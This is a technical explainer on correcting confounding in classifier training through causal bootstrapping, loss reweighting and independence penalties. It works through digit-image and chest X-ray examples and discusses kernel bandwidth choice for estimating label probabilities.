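The weights don't depend on the features, so estimating them is no harder for an image of a million pixels than for one of 784. Mao and Little (2024), in *Mechanism Learning*, make this argument for a version of causal bootstrapping that handles unrecorded confounders. Estimating the weights does get harder when the admissible set contains many variables.

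### Drawing examples or weighting their errors

Instead of drawing a new dataset, one can train on the original images and apply the weights to the classifier's errors. Training minimises a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are, averaged over the examples. The weighted version is

(1/N) Σₙ W(yₙ,uₙ) × (loss on example n)

A mistake on a dark 2 then counts 19 times as much as an equally bad mistake on a bright 2. Makar and colleagues weight the loss this way and prove that, for any given classifier, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of its loss on unconfounded data.

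The loss on a resampled dataset equals the weighted loss on average, but any one resampled dataset will depart from that average. Of the 500 draws for the label "2", between about 230 and 270 will usually be dark, so a small association between digit and brightness can remain. Each dark 2 appears about ten times on average, and each bright 2 has a 59% chance of never being drawn. The new dataset of 1,000 images would contain only about 440 different ones. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) lists the same drawbacks of resampling in general: it loses some observations, repeats others and adds randomness.

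Because of these drawbacks, weighting the loss is usually the better choice for a learning method that finds the exact minimum of the loss. Neural networks, however, train by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the training program picks one example or a small batch at random, computes the gradient (how the loss would change with each internal number), and adjusts the numbers a little to reduce the loss. The size of the adjustment depends on a setting called the learning rate. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that resampling and loss weighting have the same average gradient, but that the gradients can vary much more with weighting, because the program rarely picks a heavily weighted example and makes a very large adjustment when it does.

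In the digit example, suppose each of the 950 common images pushes one of the network's parameters in one direction, and each of the 50 exceptions pushes it equally hard in the other. If each step uses one image, their formulas give a gradient variance 5.3 times as large with loss weighting as with resampling.

An and colleagues demonstrate the consequences with a single adjustable number and two groups of examples. The loss has a minimum at −1 and a better one at 1. The group that pulls the number towards 1 makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the sample, so its weight is six. With a learning rate of 0.5, a step based on this group moves the number by three times its distance from 1, so it lands on the other side of 1, twice as far away as before. A weighted run that started at 1.1 ended up at −1 after a few steps, while a resampled run that started at 2 stayed close to 1. In a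 second example, with a learning rate of 0.12, the weighted run also left the better minimum. Both examples are artificial, but resampling also did better than weighting in the researchers' experiments on regression, classification and reinforcement learning.

In those two examples, An and colleagues drew a new batch at every training step, whereas Algorithm 1 draws once before training begins. Drawing a new batch each time seems better for a neural network, because it keeps the steps even in size and no image is permanently lost. But drawing once works with any learning method, including those that do not accept weights.

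Repeated images can also inflate test accuracy. If someone resamples the digits and then splits them at random into training and test data, almost every dark 2 will have copies in both sets, and a classifier that has memorised the image will get it right in the test. Little and Badawy suggest splitting the resampled data so that no original image appears in both sets. They also mention adding a little random variation to each drawn example so that no two are identical, but warn that with many features this can produce unrealistic data.

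### Choosing the label shares

The experimenter decides how often to set each label, so the new dataset need not keep the observed label shares. For any chosen shares π(y), the weight is π(y) / p(y|u), and the label and confounder are still independent. Mao and Little note that keeping the observed shares avoids a shift between the original and new data, while equal shares may suit datasets in which one label is rare.

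Leaving out p(y) and weighting each example by 1 / p(y|u) can also give the labels equal shares by accident, because each label then has the same total weight. For the 1,000 digits, this only changes the scale of the weights, since the two labels are equally common. For the pneumonia films, it would make the pneumonia cases, which are a minority, count as half of the data. A classifier trained with these weights would overestimate the probability of pneumonia in ordinary use unless someone corrected its output for the true rate.

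The weights can also correct the mix of confounder values. If outside data show that the true shares are p*(u), multiplying each weight by p*(u) / p(u) gives the reweighted data those shares. In the selection example, where the true share of bright images is one in five, the weights become 0.21 for a bright 2 and 16 for a dark 2, which reproduces the correct 48% for the pixel.

### Continuous targets

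If the target is a number on a continuous scale, such as the angle at which a digit slants, usually no two examples have exactly the same value. A request for a slant of 12.0 degrees would match a single image, and there would be nothing to choose between. Little and Badawy therefore replace the strict match with a kernel K, a function that is largest when two values are equal and falls off as they move apart:

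wₙ = K[yₙ − y] / (N p(y|uₙ))

Here p(y|u) is a probability density. Images with slants near 12 degrees now share the weight, and the image drawn enters the new dataset with the label 12.0 even if its real slant is 11.3. A wide kernel makes the labels less accurate, and a narrow one leaves few images to draw from. Weighting the loss avoids this tradeoff because each example keeps its own label and gets the weight p(yₙ) / p(yₙ|uₙ). It still requires estimates of both densities.

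With continuous targets, the algorithm can also resample for target values other than the observed ones. For very large datasets, Little and Badawy suggest drawing a smaller set whose target values are spread evenly over the range. Mao and Little did this in a simulated regression, using their version for unrecorded confounders. A straight line fitted to the original data had a much smaller slope than the true relation. The line fitted to the resampled data was closer to the true relation, and its error on unconfounded test data was about 0.3 units lower.

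### Software

Two packages on the Python Package Index implement the method. *CausalBootstrapping* takes a causal graph, derives the formula for the weights, lists the probabilities the user must supply or estimate, and resamples the data. *Causal Assistant* builds on it and needs only one call, which takes the graph, features, labels and confounder and returns a new set of features and labels. Its usage example has an arrow from the features to the label, so anyone copying it for a problem like the digits needs to reverse that arrow.

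## How the decision boundary moves, and which features the classifier still uses

Reweighting moves the decision boundary to a position that depends on how the features depend on the label Y and the confounder U. If some features depend only on the label and the rest only on the confounder, exact weights remove the confounder from the classifier's rule. If one feature depends on both, the classifier usually still uses the confounder, and its accuracy still changes when the relation between U and Y changes.

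### When label and confounder affect different features

In Little and Badawy's simulated dataset, one numerical feature depends only on the label and the other only on the confounder. In terms of the digits, let Y be +1 for a 2 and −1 for a 6, and let U be +1 under the bright lamp and −1 under the dim one. The feature X1, a measure of the stroke's shape, has a normal distribution with mean 1.5 for a 2 and −1.5 for a 6. The feature X2, the brightness, has mean 2.4 under the bright lamp and −2.4 under the dim one. Both have variance 1. Suppose for now that the digits are equally common and that U equals Y in 95% of the images.

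The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of a 2 divided by the probability of a 6, given the features. The best classifier answers "2" when they are positive, so the boundary lies where they are zero. Since X1 depends only on Y and X2 only on U, they split into two terms:

log [p(x1|+1) / p(x1|−1)] + log [Σᵤ p(x2|u) p(u|+1) / Σᵤ p(x2|u) p(u|−1)]

In the first term, the two normal densities are proportional to exp(−(x1 − 1.5)²/2) and exp(−(x1 + 1.5)²/2). The squares cancel and leave 3x1.

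The second term depends on how the lamps are distributed for each digit. After reweighting, p(u|+1) and p(u|−1) both equal p(u), so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The interventional log-odds are therefore just **3x1**, and the boundary is a vertical line at x1 = 0. In the observed data, the shares are 0.95 and 0.05, and the log-odds are

**3x1 + log [(19 exp(4.8x2) + 1) / (exp(4.8x2) + 19)]**

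The added term levels off at log 19, or 2.94, for very bright images and at −2.94 for very dark ones, because even knowing for certain which lamp was on would give odds of only 19 to 1 on the digit. Brightness can therefore change the predicted digit only when x1 lies between −0.98 and 0.98. For example, an image with x1 = −0.5 and x2 = 2 is bright and has a stroke that looks slightly more like a 6. Its interventional log-odds are −1.5, or an 18% probability of a 2. Its observational log-odds are −1.5 + 2.94 = 1.44, or 81%, so the prediction changes from 6 to 2.

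### What the trained classifier did

Little and Badawy used linear discriminant analysis, which can only draw a straight boundary. It treats the examples of each label as a Gaussian cloud, assumes that the two clouds have the same shape, and computes one coefficient per feature as

Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average feature values for the two labels, and Σ is the covariance matrix within a label, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For the confounded data, the formula gives the score 3X1 + 2.06X2, so the boundary is slanted. The reweighted images have the same average brightness for both digits, so the coefficient of X2 becomes zero and the boundary becomes vertical.

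The classifier trained on confounded data scored 97% on a confounded test set and 73% on an unconfounded one. When trained on resampled data, it scored 95% and 91%. The caption of the results table describes the classes as balanced, but under the parameters in the appendix they don't seem to be. U takes one of its values 85% of the time and Y matches it with probability 0.95, so 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 81.5% of the confounded examples are in one class. Only the unconfounded test set has equal classes.

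One can calculate what linear discriminant analysis should score with unlimited data under each reading:

| Training data | Test data | Reported | Expected with balanced classes | Expected with the appendix's parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confounded | Confounded | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Confounded | Unconfounded | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| Resampled | Confounded | 95% | 93% | 95% |
| Resampled | Unconfounded | 91% | 93% | 91% |

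The appendix's parameters reproduce all four figures, so the confounded samples were probably unbalanced. The classifier would then have learned to favour the class that made up 81.5% of its training data, which lowers accuracy on a test set with equal classes. This would explain the drop from 95% to 91%, which otherwise looks like a remnant of the confounding. Under either explanation, back-door adjustment improves accuracy on unconfounded data from 73% to 91%.

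The result does not depend on the normal distributions. Puli and colleagues point out that a classifier fitted to the reweighted distribution does not use the features that depend on the confounder if each feature is a noisy function of the label or the confounder, but not both.

### When one feature mixes the two

Little and Badawy's digit images are less tidy, because the brightening raises the pixels under the stroke as well as the background. Let X1 now be the grey value of a pixel that 2s usually cover with ink and 6s usually do not, and let X2 be the grey value of a pixel in the corner, which neither digit reaches. On a convenient scale,

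X1 = Y + U + ε₁ and X2 = U + ε₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent noise with a normal distribution and a variance of 1. Y and U are still +1 or −1, the digits are equally common, and U equals Y in 95% of the training images.

After exact reweighting, each digit appears under each lamp equally often. Among images of one digit, X1 and X2 then both have a variance of 2, one unit from the lamp and one from the noise. Their covariance is 1, because they share the lamp. The averages for the two digits differ by 2 in X1 and by nothing in X2. The coefficients follow from the formula:

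- The inverse of the covariance matrix has 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 off it.
- Multiplying it by the difference in averages, (2, 0), gives (4/3, −2/3).
- Only the ratio of the coefficients affects the boundary, so the score is **2X1 − X2**.

Substituting the definitions of X1 and X2 gives

2X1 − X2 = 2Y + U + (2ε₁ − ε₂)

U is still in the score, with half the influence of Y. The noise has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, and so a standard deviation of 2.24. If U equals Y, the average score lies 3 units on the correct side of zero, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(3/2.24) = 91.0%, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If U differs from Y, the margin is only 1 unit and the probability is Φ(1/2.24) = 67.3%. The accuracy on each test set is a mix of these two figures:

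- Confounded: 0.95 × 91.0% + 0.05 × 67.3% = 90%
- Unconfounded: 0.5 × 91.0% + 0.5 × 67.3% = 79%
- Reversed: 0.05 × 91.0% + 0.95 × 67.3% = 68%

Without weights, U averages 0.9 among the 2s and −0.9 among the 6s, with a variance of 0.19 within each digit. The averages of X1 and X2 then differ by 3.8 and 1.8, both variances are 1.19 and the covariance is 0.19. The resulting score is 2.09X1 + 0.71X2, which equals 2.09Y + 2.80U plus noise with a standard deviation of 2.21, so the lamp influences the score more than the digit does. The classifier correctly classifies 98.7% of the images in which U equals Y and 37.4% of the others.

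Two further classifiers are useful for comparison. One uses X1 alone, and the other uses X1 − X2, in which U cancels.

| Score | Confounded test | Unconfounded test | Reversed test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained without weights: 2.09X1 + 0.71X2 | 96% | 68% | 40% |
| X1 alone | 95% | 74% | 52% |
| Trained with exact weights: 2X1 − X2 | 90% | 79% | 68% |
| U cancelled: X1 − X2 | 76% | 76% | 76% |

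Weighting helps a great deal here, but accuracy still depends on how often U equals Y in future images, and so does which of the four classifiers is best. The unweighted classifier is the most accurate when U equals Y in more than about 93% of images, X1 alone is best between about 72% and 93%, the weighted classifier (2X1 − X2) is best between 37% and 72%, and X1 − X2, which cancels U, is best below 37%. The weighted classifier is therefore the better choice if the association between U and Y is expected to disappear, and X1 − X2 is better if the concern is a complete reversal.

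A more flexible classifier would not avoid the problem, because the exact best rule for the reweighted data still depends on the corner pixel. The rule is a curve that gives the answer "2" when X1 exceeds a threshold, which is −1 when the corner is very dark and +1 when it is very bright.

### Independent overall, dependent given the features

Weighting makes U independent of Y across the whole training set, but it does not make them conditionally independent, meaning independent among images with the same features.

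Suppose an image in the reweighted data has X1 = 0. This value is most likely to come from a 2 under the dim lamp or a 6 under the bright one, and by symmetry the probability of a 2 is 50%. If we also know that the lamp was dim, the probability rises to 88%. If it was bright, the probability falls to 12%. X1 is a collider on the path Y → X1 ← U, so fixing its value creates an association between digit and lamp. A classifier always works with fixed feature values, so estimating U from the features can help it predict the label even when U is independent of the label.

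This also explains the negative coefficient of X2. In the reweighted data, the corner pixel has no association with the digit, but the classifier uses it to subtract the lamp's contribution from X1. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model may still need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high.

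*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the usual textbook case, which has no noise. The first feature is a signal plus a disturbance and the second is the disturbance alone, so subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly. In the pixel example, X2 is noisy. The best linear estimate of U from X2 is X2/2, so the classifier subtracts X2/2 from X1, which gives the same boundary as 2X1 − X2. Half of the lamp's effect on X1 remains. If the corner pixel showed the lamp without noise, the trained classifier would subtract the lamp's entire effect and score 84% on every test set. In the brightened digit images, plain background pixels have a grey value of either 0 or 100, which reveals the lamp exactly, so exact weights can work well on these images even though brightening alters the stroke.

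A non-zero coefficient on a confounder's feature therefore does not prove that reweighting failed. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) describes a two-feature model in which the best possible classifier must put weight on a feature that carries no information about the class. Methods that score the importance of each feature do not resolve this difficulty either, because they do not distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, according to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023). If the training data record U, measuring accuracy on held-out images separately for each combination of label and confounder is more informative. In the pixel example, the gap between 91% and 67% would show how much the classifier still depends on the lamp, and the two figures can be used to calculate its accuracy for any future share of images in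 which U equals Y.

### Requiring conditional independence

Puli and colleagues show that the remaining dependence can do serious harm. In one of their experiments, the label Y is 0 or 1, and the confounder U is a continuous number that tends to be higher when Y is 1. One feature is centred on Y − U with a variance of 9, and the other is centred on Y + U with a variance of only 0.01. Adding the features cancels U, but the sum is as noisy as the first feature, so the classifier does better on the training data by relying on the second. This reliance is harmful on the test data, where the relation between U and Y is reversed and stronger.

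Their classifier trained on unweighted data scored 84% on new data like the training set and 39% on the test set. By the same calculation as for the pixels, a linear discriminant fitted to exactly reweighted data would score about 46% on the test set, still below the 50% expected by chance.

Their solution, nuisance-randomized distillation, starts with the same weights, p(y) / p(y|u). It then trains a network to compute a summary of the features, r(X), and predicts the label from the summary alone. In the reweighted data, Y and U must be independent given r(X), so that U adds no information about the label once r(X) is known. For the pixels, X1 − X2 meets this requirement, but 2X1 − X2 does not.

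The requirement comes with a guarantee. If it holds, then for any possible value u of the confounder,

q(y|r(x)) = p(y) p(r(x)|y,u) / Σᵧ′ p(y′) p(r(x)|y′,u)

where q again refers to the reweighted data. Everything on the right stays the same when only the relation between U and Y changes. Puli and colleagues prove that such a classifier, measured by the probabilities it assigns to the correct labels, never does worse on any of these test distributions than ignoring the features and always predicting the label shares.

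There is a trap in the requirement, because a useless summary can satisfy it. The corner pixel X2 depends only on the lamp and noise, so in the reweighted data it leaves Y and U independent while saying nothing about the digit. Training can get stuck at such a summary. Puli and colleagues therefore impose a stricter condition, that the label and the summary *together* be independent of U. Their training objective is to maximise

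E[log p(y|r(x))] − λ I([y, r(x)]; u)

over the reweighted data. The first part rewards accurate predictions. I is the mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only when the two sides are independent, and λ sets the size of the penalty. To estimate I, they train a second network, the critic, to tell real combinations of label, summary and confounder from combinations in which the confounder value comes from another example. If the critic can only guess, the penalty is close to zero.

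With this penalty, the test score in the two-feature experiment rose to 58%. The sum of the two features, which is the best linear summary that removes U, scored 62%. The method also improved on ordinary training in three image tasks with reversed test sets. For pneumonia on chest X-rays, for example, the score rose from 37% to 61%. Those comparisons are with unweighted training, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the penalty.

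### What the stricter condition costs

Requiring full independence from U can discard useful information. Puli and colleagues prove this with an example that can be adapted to the lamps. Suppose a detector identifies the digit correctly 90% of the time under the dim lamp but only 50% of the time, which is chance, under the bright one, and a second feature shows which lamp was on. A classifier should then use the detector's output only in dim light. This is safe because the features already contain everything about the lamp that matters for predicting the digit. With equal numbers of bright and dim images, the classifier is right 70% of the time.

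A summary that meets the stricter condition must have the same distribution under both lamps for any given digit. Neither feature carries information about the digit under the bright lamp, so the summary can't carry any under the dim lamp either. A classifier that uses the summary therefore does no better than chance, which is 50% accuracy. Conditional independence alone would have allowed the classifier with 70% accuracy.

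In the pixel example, cancelling U causes a much smaller drop in accuracy on the unconfounded test set, from 79% to 76%. Accuracy on the reversed test set rises from 68% to 76%.

### Why weights alone are sometimes enough

Makar and colleagues also combine the weights with an independence penalty, but reach a different conclusion about the weights. They prove that, with unlimited data, the best classifier on the reweighted distribution does not use the confounder at all, and that its expected loss is the same however U and Y are related. They argue that the penalty helps mainly because real datasets are limited and weighting makes the results more variable.

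The disagreement comes from Makar and colleagues' assumption that the label affects the features only through some part of them that can be recovered exactly from X. This would hold if the corner pixel were noise-free, because X1 − X2 would equal Y + ε₁, and weighting alone would then give 84% everywhere. With a noisy corner pixel, no calculation recovers Y + ε₁ from the two grey values, so the proof no longer applies. In real data, how nearly the assumption holds therefore depends on how precisely the features reveal the confounder. A hospital that affects almost every part of an X-ray may come close to the noise-free case, but a patient's age, which an image reveals only roughly, probably does not.

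Their penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy to compare the distribution of the network's internal summary between the two values of U, again in the weighted data. This discrepancy is the largest difference between the two groups in the average of any function from a chosen class. For linear classifiers, they show that the penalty limits the coefficients along the direction in which the two groups' averages differ. In the reweighted pixel data, bright images exceed dark ones by 2 in both X1 and X2, so a strict penalty forces the two coefficients to sum to zero, which turns 2X1 − X2 into X1 − X2.

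Makar and colleagues tested the weights and the penalty separately on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confounder. In training, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. In the shifted test set, both rates were 50%.

| Training method | AUC, same relation as in training | AUC, shifted test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither weights nor penalty | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
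| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

These are averages over only five runs, and the unweighted network varied a lot between runs, but adding the penalty clearly helped more than weighting alone. The penalty may have made training less variable or removed a dependence that the weights leave behind, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Makar and colleagues also show that in unweighted data, a summary that is independent of U has to give up information about Y, because U and Y are associated. The penalty-only row illustrates this result, which is why they apply the penalty to weighted data. One can avoid the conflict by requiring independence from U among examples with the same label, the condition that Veitch and colleagues derived for labels that cause the features. This condition does not depend on how U and Y are related, so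 it needs no weights. Makar and colleagues tried this version and got an AUC of 0.71 on the shifted test set. They suspect that splitting each small training batch by label makes the penalty hard to estimate.

### Later work

In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) examined the same weights under several causal graphs. When the label and the confounder U jointly affect part of the features, they conclude that balancing is not enough and recommend penalising dependence on U within each label. They demonstrated this with digit images that had a strip of coloured noise, whose colour depended on whether the label *or* the confounder was 1. A network trained on balanced data scored 90% on images of the same kind and 67% on "disentangled" ones, with 0% in the worst group.

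This test is harsher than one that changes only the relation between U and Y. Under the "or" rule, an image with label 1 never has the colour that stands for 0, so a network can learn that this colour always means label 0. The collapse of one whole group suggests that the test images broke the rule, which would change p(x|y,u), and reweighting by U and Y does not protect against such a change.

McConnell (2025), in *Meta Learning not to Learn*, extends the method of Puli and colleagues to networks that learn many related tasks from a few examples each. In a simulation, every task shifted both features by its own constant, and some networks received that constant as an extra input. Without weights and a penalty, this input improved predictions on familiar data but made them much worse when the relation between U and Y changed. McConnell argues that knowing the constant makes it easier to infer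 U from the features. Even with the weights and penalty, some of this effect remained because the learned summary still contained a little information about U. The remaining effect disappeared when the critic also received the constant.

Other recent methods differ in where they impose independence:

- *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) uses data that include some real interventions and penalises dependence between learned features only on those samples. It adds a term that keeps each feature related to its own label, since irrelevant features would also satisfy the penalty.
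- *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) requires the extracted features to be independent of the confounder given the label. For Gaussian data, it reduces this to a zero correlation that is easy to compute, and it can use recorded stand-ins for the confounder.
- *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) works on the input at the time of prediction. To predict someone's occupation from a biography without relying on gender, it has a language model rewrite the names and pronouns and leave the rest of the text unchanged. This depends on being able to edit the confounder's traces separately, which is much easier for pronouns than for a lamp that has altered every pixel.

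## Estimating the label probability: counts, kernel density estimates and classifiers

For the digits, the label probability p(y|u) came from a table with four cells. A table like this doesn't work for a continuous confounder, such as a patient's age or the exact strength of a lamp, because few examples share the same value. The estimate has to pool examples with similar values, and how widely it pools them determines how much of the confounding the weights remove.

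### Counting

When U has only a few possible values, the estimate is a ratio of counts:

p̂(y|u) = (number of examples with label y and confounder value u) / (number of examples with confounder value u)

The hat marks an estimate. For the dark 2s, the estimate is 25/500, or 5%. Little and Badawy call their method "parameter-free" when both Y and U are discrete, because there is nothing to tune. They say that the randomness of resampling is then the only error the method adds to those already in the data.

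We can treat several discrete confounders as one by giving each combination of their values its own value. Two lamps, three scanner models and four kinds of paper make 24 combinations, and some labels may never occur in some of them.

One can also count with a continuous confounder after cutting its range into bins, but this leaves some confounding inside each bin. Suppose the lamp has a dial, and the readings are normally distributed with mean +1 for the 2s, mean −1 for the 6s and variance 1 within each digit. Both digits are equally common. The correct probability is then

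p(2|u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2u))

If we only record whether the reading is above or below zero, the weights make the two halves of the dial equally common for both digits. But the 2s in each half still have higher readings than the 6s. After weighting, the average reading is 0.38 for the 2s and −0.38 for the 6s, so 38% of the original gap remains, however many images we collect. More bins would reduce the remaining gap but leave fewer images in each bin.

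### Kernel density estimates

A kernel density estimate avoids fixed bins. Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, describes it as a sum of "bumps" placed at the observations. For a single confounder,

p̂(u) = (1/(Nh)) Σₙ K((u − uₙ)/h)

The kernel K sets the shape of the bump, and the bandwidth h sets its width. K is often the Gaussian, the bell curve of the normal distribution. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Density Estimation* state that the bandwidth matters a lot, while the shape of the kernel matters little.

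To get p(y|u), we estimate the density of u together with label y and divide it by the density of u. The factor 1/(Nh) cancels:

p̂(y|u) = (sum of K((u − uₙ)/h) over examples with label y) / (sum of K((u − uₙ)/h) over all examples)

The kernel density estimate gives more weight to examples whose confounder values are close to u, and a label's estimated probability is its share of the total weight. For example, suppose there are three images, a 2 with a dial reading of 0 and two 6s with readings of 1 and 2. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 1, their relative weights at u = 0 are 1, 0.61 and 0.14, so the estimated probability of a 2 is 1/1.74, or 57%. A bandwidth of 0.5 gives 88%, and a bandwidth of 2 gives 40%.

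### The kernel derivation of the weights

Little and Badawy also use kernels to derive the weights themselves. For a single confounder, the derivation in their appendix takes five steps:

1. **Rewrite the adjustment formula.** With an integral in place of the sum over u, it becomes p(x|do(y)) = ∫ p(x,y,u) / p(y|u) du.
2. **Replace the joint density with a kernel estimate.** This is p(x,y,u) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ K[x − xₙ] K[y − yₙ] K[u − uₙ], with one bump per example. The kernels for the three variables can differ.
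3. **Move the integral inside the sum.** Only K[u − uₙ] and p(y|u) depend on u, so each example contributes K[x − xₙ] K[y − yₙ] ∫ K[u − uₙ] / p(y|u) du.
4. **Apply the "reproducing property".** This says that ∫ K[u − uₙ] f(u) du = f(uₙ) for a function f. With f(u) = 1/p(y|u), the integral becomes 1/p(y|uₙ).
5. **Insert the estimate.** Replacing p(y|uₙ) with p̂(y|uₙ) gives wₙ = K[yₙ − y] / (N p̂(y|uₙ)).

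The fourth step is exact if K is a point mass, because the integral then equals f(uₙ). With a Gaussian kernel, the integral averages f over the neighbourhood of uₙ. In the dial example, 1/p(2|u) is 21 at a reading of −1.5, but its average under a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.5 is 34. A Gaussian kernel does have a reproducing property, but it involves a special inner product, not this ordinary integral. The same smoothing affects density estimates. According to the Carnegie Mellon University notes, the average of many kernel density estimates is a smoothed version of the true density.

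The final formula is still correct, because deriving it doesn't require the approximation. One can use point masses for U in the second step, or derive the weights directly, as before, without any kernels. In both cases, smoothing enters only through the estimate p̂(y|u).

The kernel derivation doesn't require a density estimate for the images either, although the product in the second step looks like one. Little and Badawy use a point mass for X, so drawing from it returns an original image.

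### Why both bandwidth extremes undo the adjustment

Silverman notes that a kernel density estimate turns into a row of spikes as the bandwidth approaches zero, and that a very large bandwidth hides all detail. At both extremes, the weights no longer adjust for confounding.

Suppose U is continuous and no two examples have the same value. As the bandwidth h shrinks, the kernel weights of all other examples at uₙ fall to zero. The estimate p̂(yₙ|uₙ) then depends only on example n, whose label is yₙ, so it approaches 1. Every example with the requested label then gets the weight 1/N, and resampling reproduces the original confounded data.

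This can happen even when an example has close neighbours. Take one image of a 2 among 19 images of 6s, all at nearly the same dial reading. The probability of a 2 there is about 1/20, so the 2 should get a weight of 20 (leaving out the factor 1/N). Now let the bandwidth be so small that each neighbour's kernel value is only 0.01, compared with 1 for the image itself. With a Gaussian kernel, this means the neighbours are about three bandwidths away. The estimate is

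p̂(2|u) = 1 / (1 + 19 × 0.01) = 0.84

and the weight is 1.2. If the 6s are equally far from one another, each of them gets a weight of 1.01. The 2 should count 19 times as much as each 6, but it counts only 1.2 times as much.

As h grows, all examples vote almost equally wherever u lies, and p̂(y|u) approaches the overall share of the label, p(y). The weights are again the same for all examples with a given label. In the dial example, we can calculate how quickly this happens. With unlimited data, a Gaussian kernel raises the variance of the readings within each digit from 1 to 1 + h², which changes the estimate to

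p̂(2|u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2u/(1 + h²)))

The resulting weights leave part of the gap between the two digits' average readings:

| Bandwidth | Share of the gap that remains after weighting |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 83% |

A third of the gap remains with a bandwidth of 0.5. That bandwidth is only half the standard deviation of the readings within a digit, and a plot of the estimated density would still look reasonable.

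If the bandwidth is much too small, the sum of the weights for one label approaches p(y) (0.5 for the digits) instead of 1, so checking the sum reveals the problem. The sum does not reveal a bandwidth that is too large; detecting that requires comparing the weighted average reading of the 2s with the average reading in the whole dataset.

### Choosing the bandwidth

The Carnegie Mellon University notes give one simple formula for the bandwidth, the normal reference rule, h = 1.06 σ N^(−1/5), where σ is the standard deviation of the data. It minimises the approximate error of the density estimate when the true density is normal. For 1,000 images in the dial example, the rule gives a bandwidth of 0.38, and smoothing alone would then leave 22% of the gap. For 100,000 images, it gives a bandwidth of 0.15, which would leave 4%. A bandwidth that suits the density of u can therefore be too wide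 for the weights.

Leave-one-out cross-validation chooses the bandwidth from the data. It removes each example in turn, estimates the density from the rest and checks how well the estimate fits the removed example. According to the notes, however, the usual version, which minimises the squared error of the density, chooses a bandwidth of zero if the data contain ties, which are common in ages recorded in whole years and dial readings recorded in whole steps.

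It makes more sense to test the label probability directly, for instance by choosing the bandwidth with the smallest value of

−(1/N) Σₙ log p̂₋ₙ(yₙ|uₙ)

where p̂₋ₙ is the estimate without example n. This quantity is large when the estimate gives a low probability to the label that actually occurred. If the bandwidth is close to zero, p̂₋ₙ depends almost entirely on the nearest other example. It is then nearly certain of that example's label, and a single neighbour with a different label makes the penalty enormous. If the bandwidth is very large, the estimate is no better than the overall label shares. Ties do much less harm here, because at a small bandwidth the estimate becomes a count of the other examples with the same reading.

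Using leave-one-out estimates to calculate the weights is riskier. The lone 2 among nineteen 6s has no other 2 near it, so its leave-one-out probability is zero, or close to zero if there are 2s further away, and its weight can grow without limit. If the 2 is included and the bandwidth is wide enough to count all twenty images equally, the estimate is 1/20, which is correct. The difference hardly matters in larger groups. For the 25 dark 2s, leaving one out changes the probability from 25/500 to 24/499 and the weight from 20 to 20.8. A reasonable compromise is to leave examples out when choosing the bandwidth and include them when calculating the weights, as ordinary counting does.

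A single bandwidth may also suit some parts of the data and not others. Silverman points out that a fixed bandwidth produces spurious noise in the long tails of a distribution, and that smoothing enough to remove it blurs the centre. In the dial example, the 2s with the largest weights lie in the lower tail of the readings, where the estimate is based on few images.

### More confounders need many more data

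A kernel estimate depends on having enough examples near each value of U. Suppose the values of U are spread evenly and the kernel covers a tenth of their range. Then about one example in ten is close enough to contribute to the estimate. With two independent confounders like this, one in a hundred is close enough on both, and with eight, only one in 100 million is close enough on all of them. A wider kernel includes more examples but leaves more of the confounding in place.

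In the standard theory for smooth densities, the best achievable mean squared error with d confounders shrinks in proportion to N^(−4/(4+d)). Halving the error takes 2.4 times as many examples with one confounder and 8 times as many with eight. *The curse of dimensionality*, a chapter of statistics notes, uses this rate to calculate the sample sizes that would match the accuracy of 100 examples in one dimension:

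| Number of continuous confounders | Examples needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 251 |
| 3 | 631 |
| 4 | 1,585 |
| 6 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 63,096 |

These figures leave out constants that also change with the dimension, so they only indicate how fast the requirement grows. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives the same exponential growth by balancing the blurring against the random variation of the estimate.

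Mao and Little faced this problem with their version of causal bootstrapping for unrecorded confounders, which needs the distribution of a mediator given the label. In their brain-scan experiment, the mediator was an image of the bleeding region that radiologists had outlined, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. They considered estimating a distribution over such images impractical, so they trained a network to compress each image into ten numbers, one of which was always zero. At the rate above, nine dimensions would require about 158,000 examples to match 100 in one dimension, and their dataset had fewer than 3,000 scan slices. Their classifier did well on an unconfounded test set, but they had built that set with the same estimated weights, so the result is weak evidence that the estimates were accurate.

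One way to reduce the requirement is to treat the confounders as independent within each label and multiply their separate densities. This needs only one-dimensional estimates, but it counts the same evidence twice if the confounders are related. Suppose the digit data record the lamp in two columns that always agree. The true odds that a dark image shows a 2 are 1 to 19, but multiplying the two columns' contributions gives 1 to 361, which raises the weight of a dark 2 from 20 to 362.

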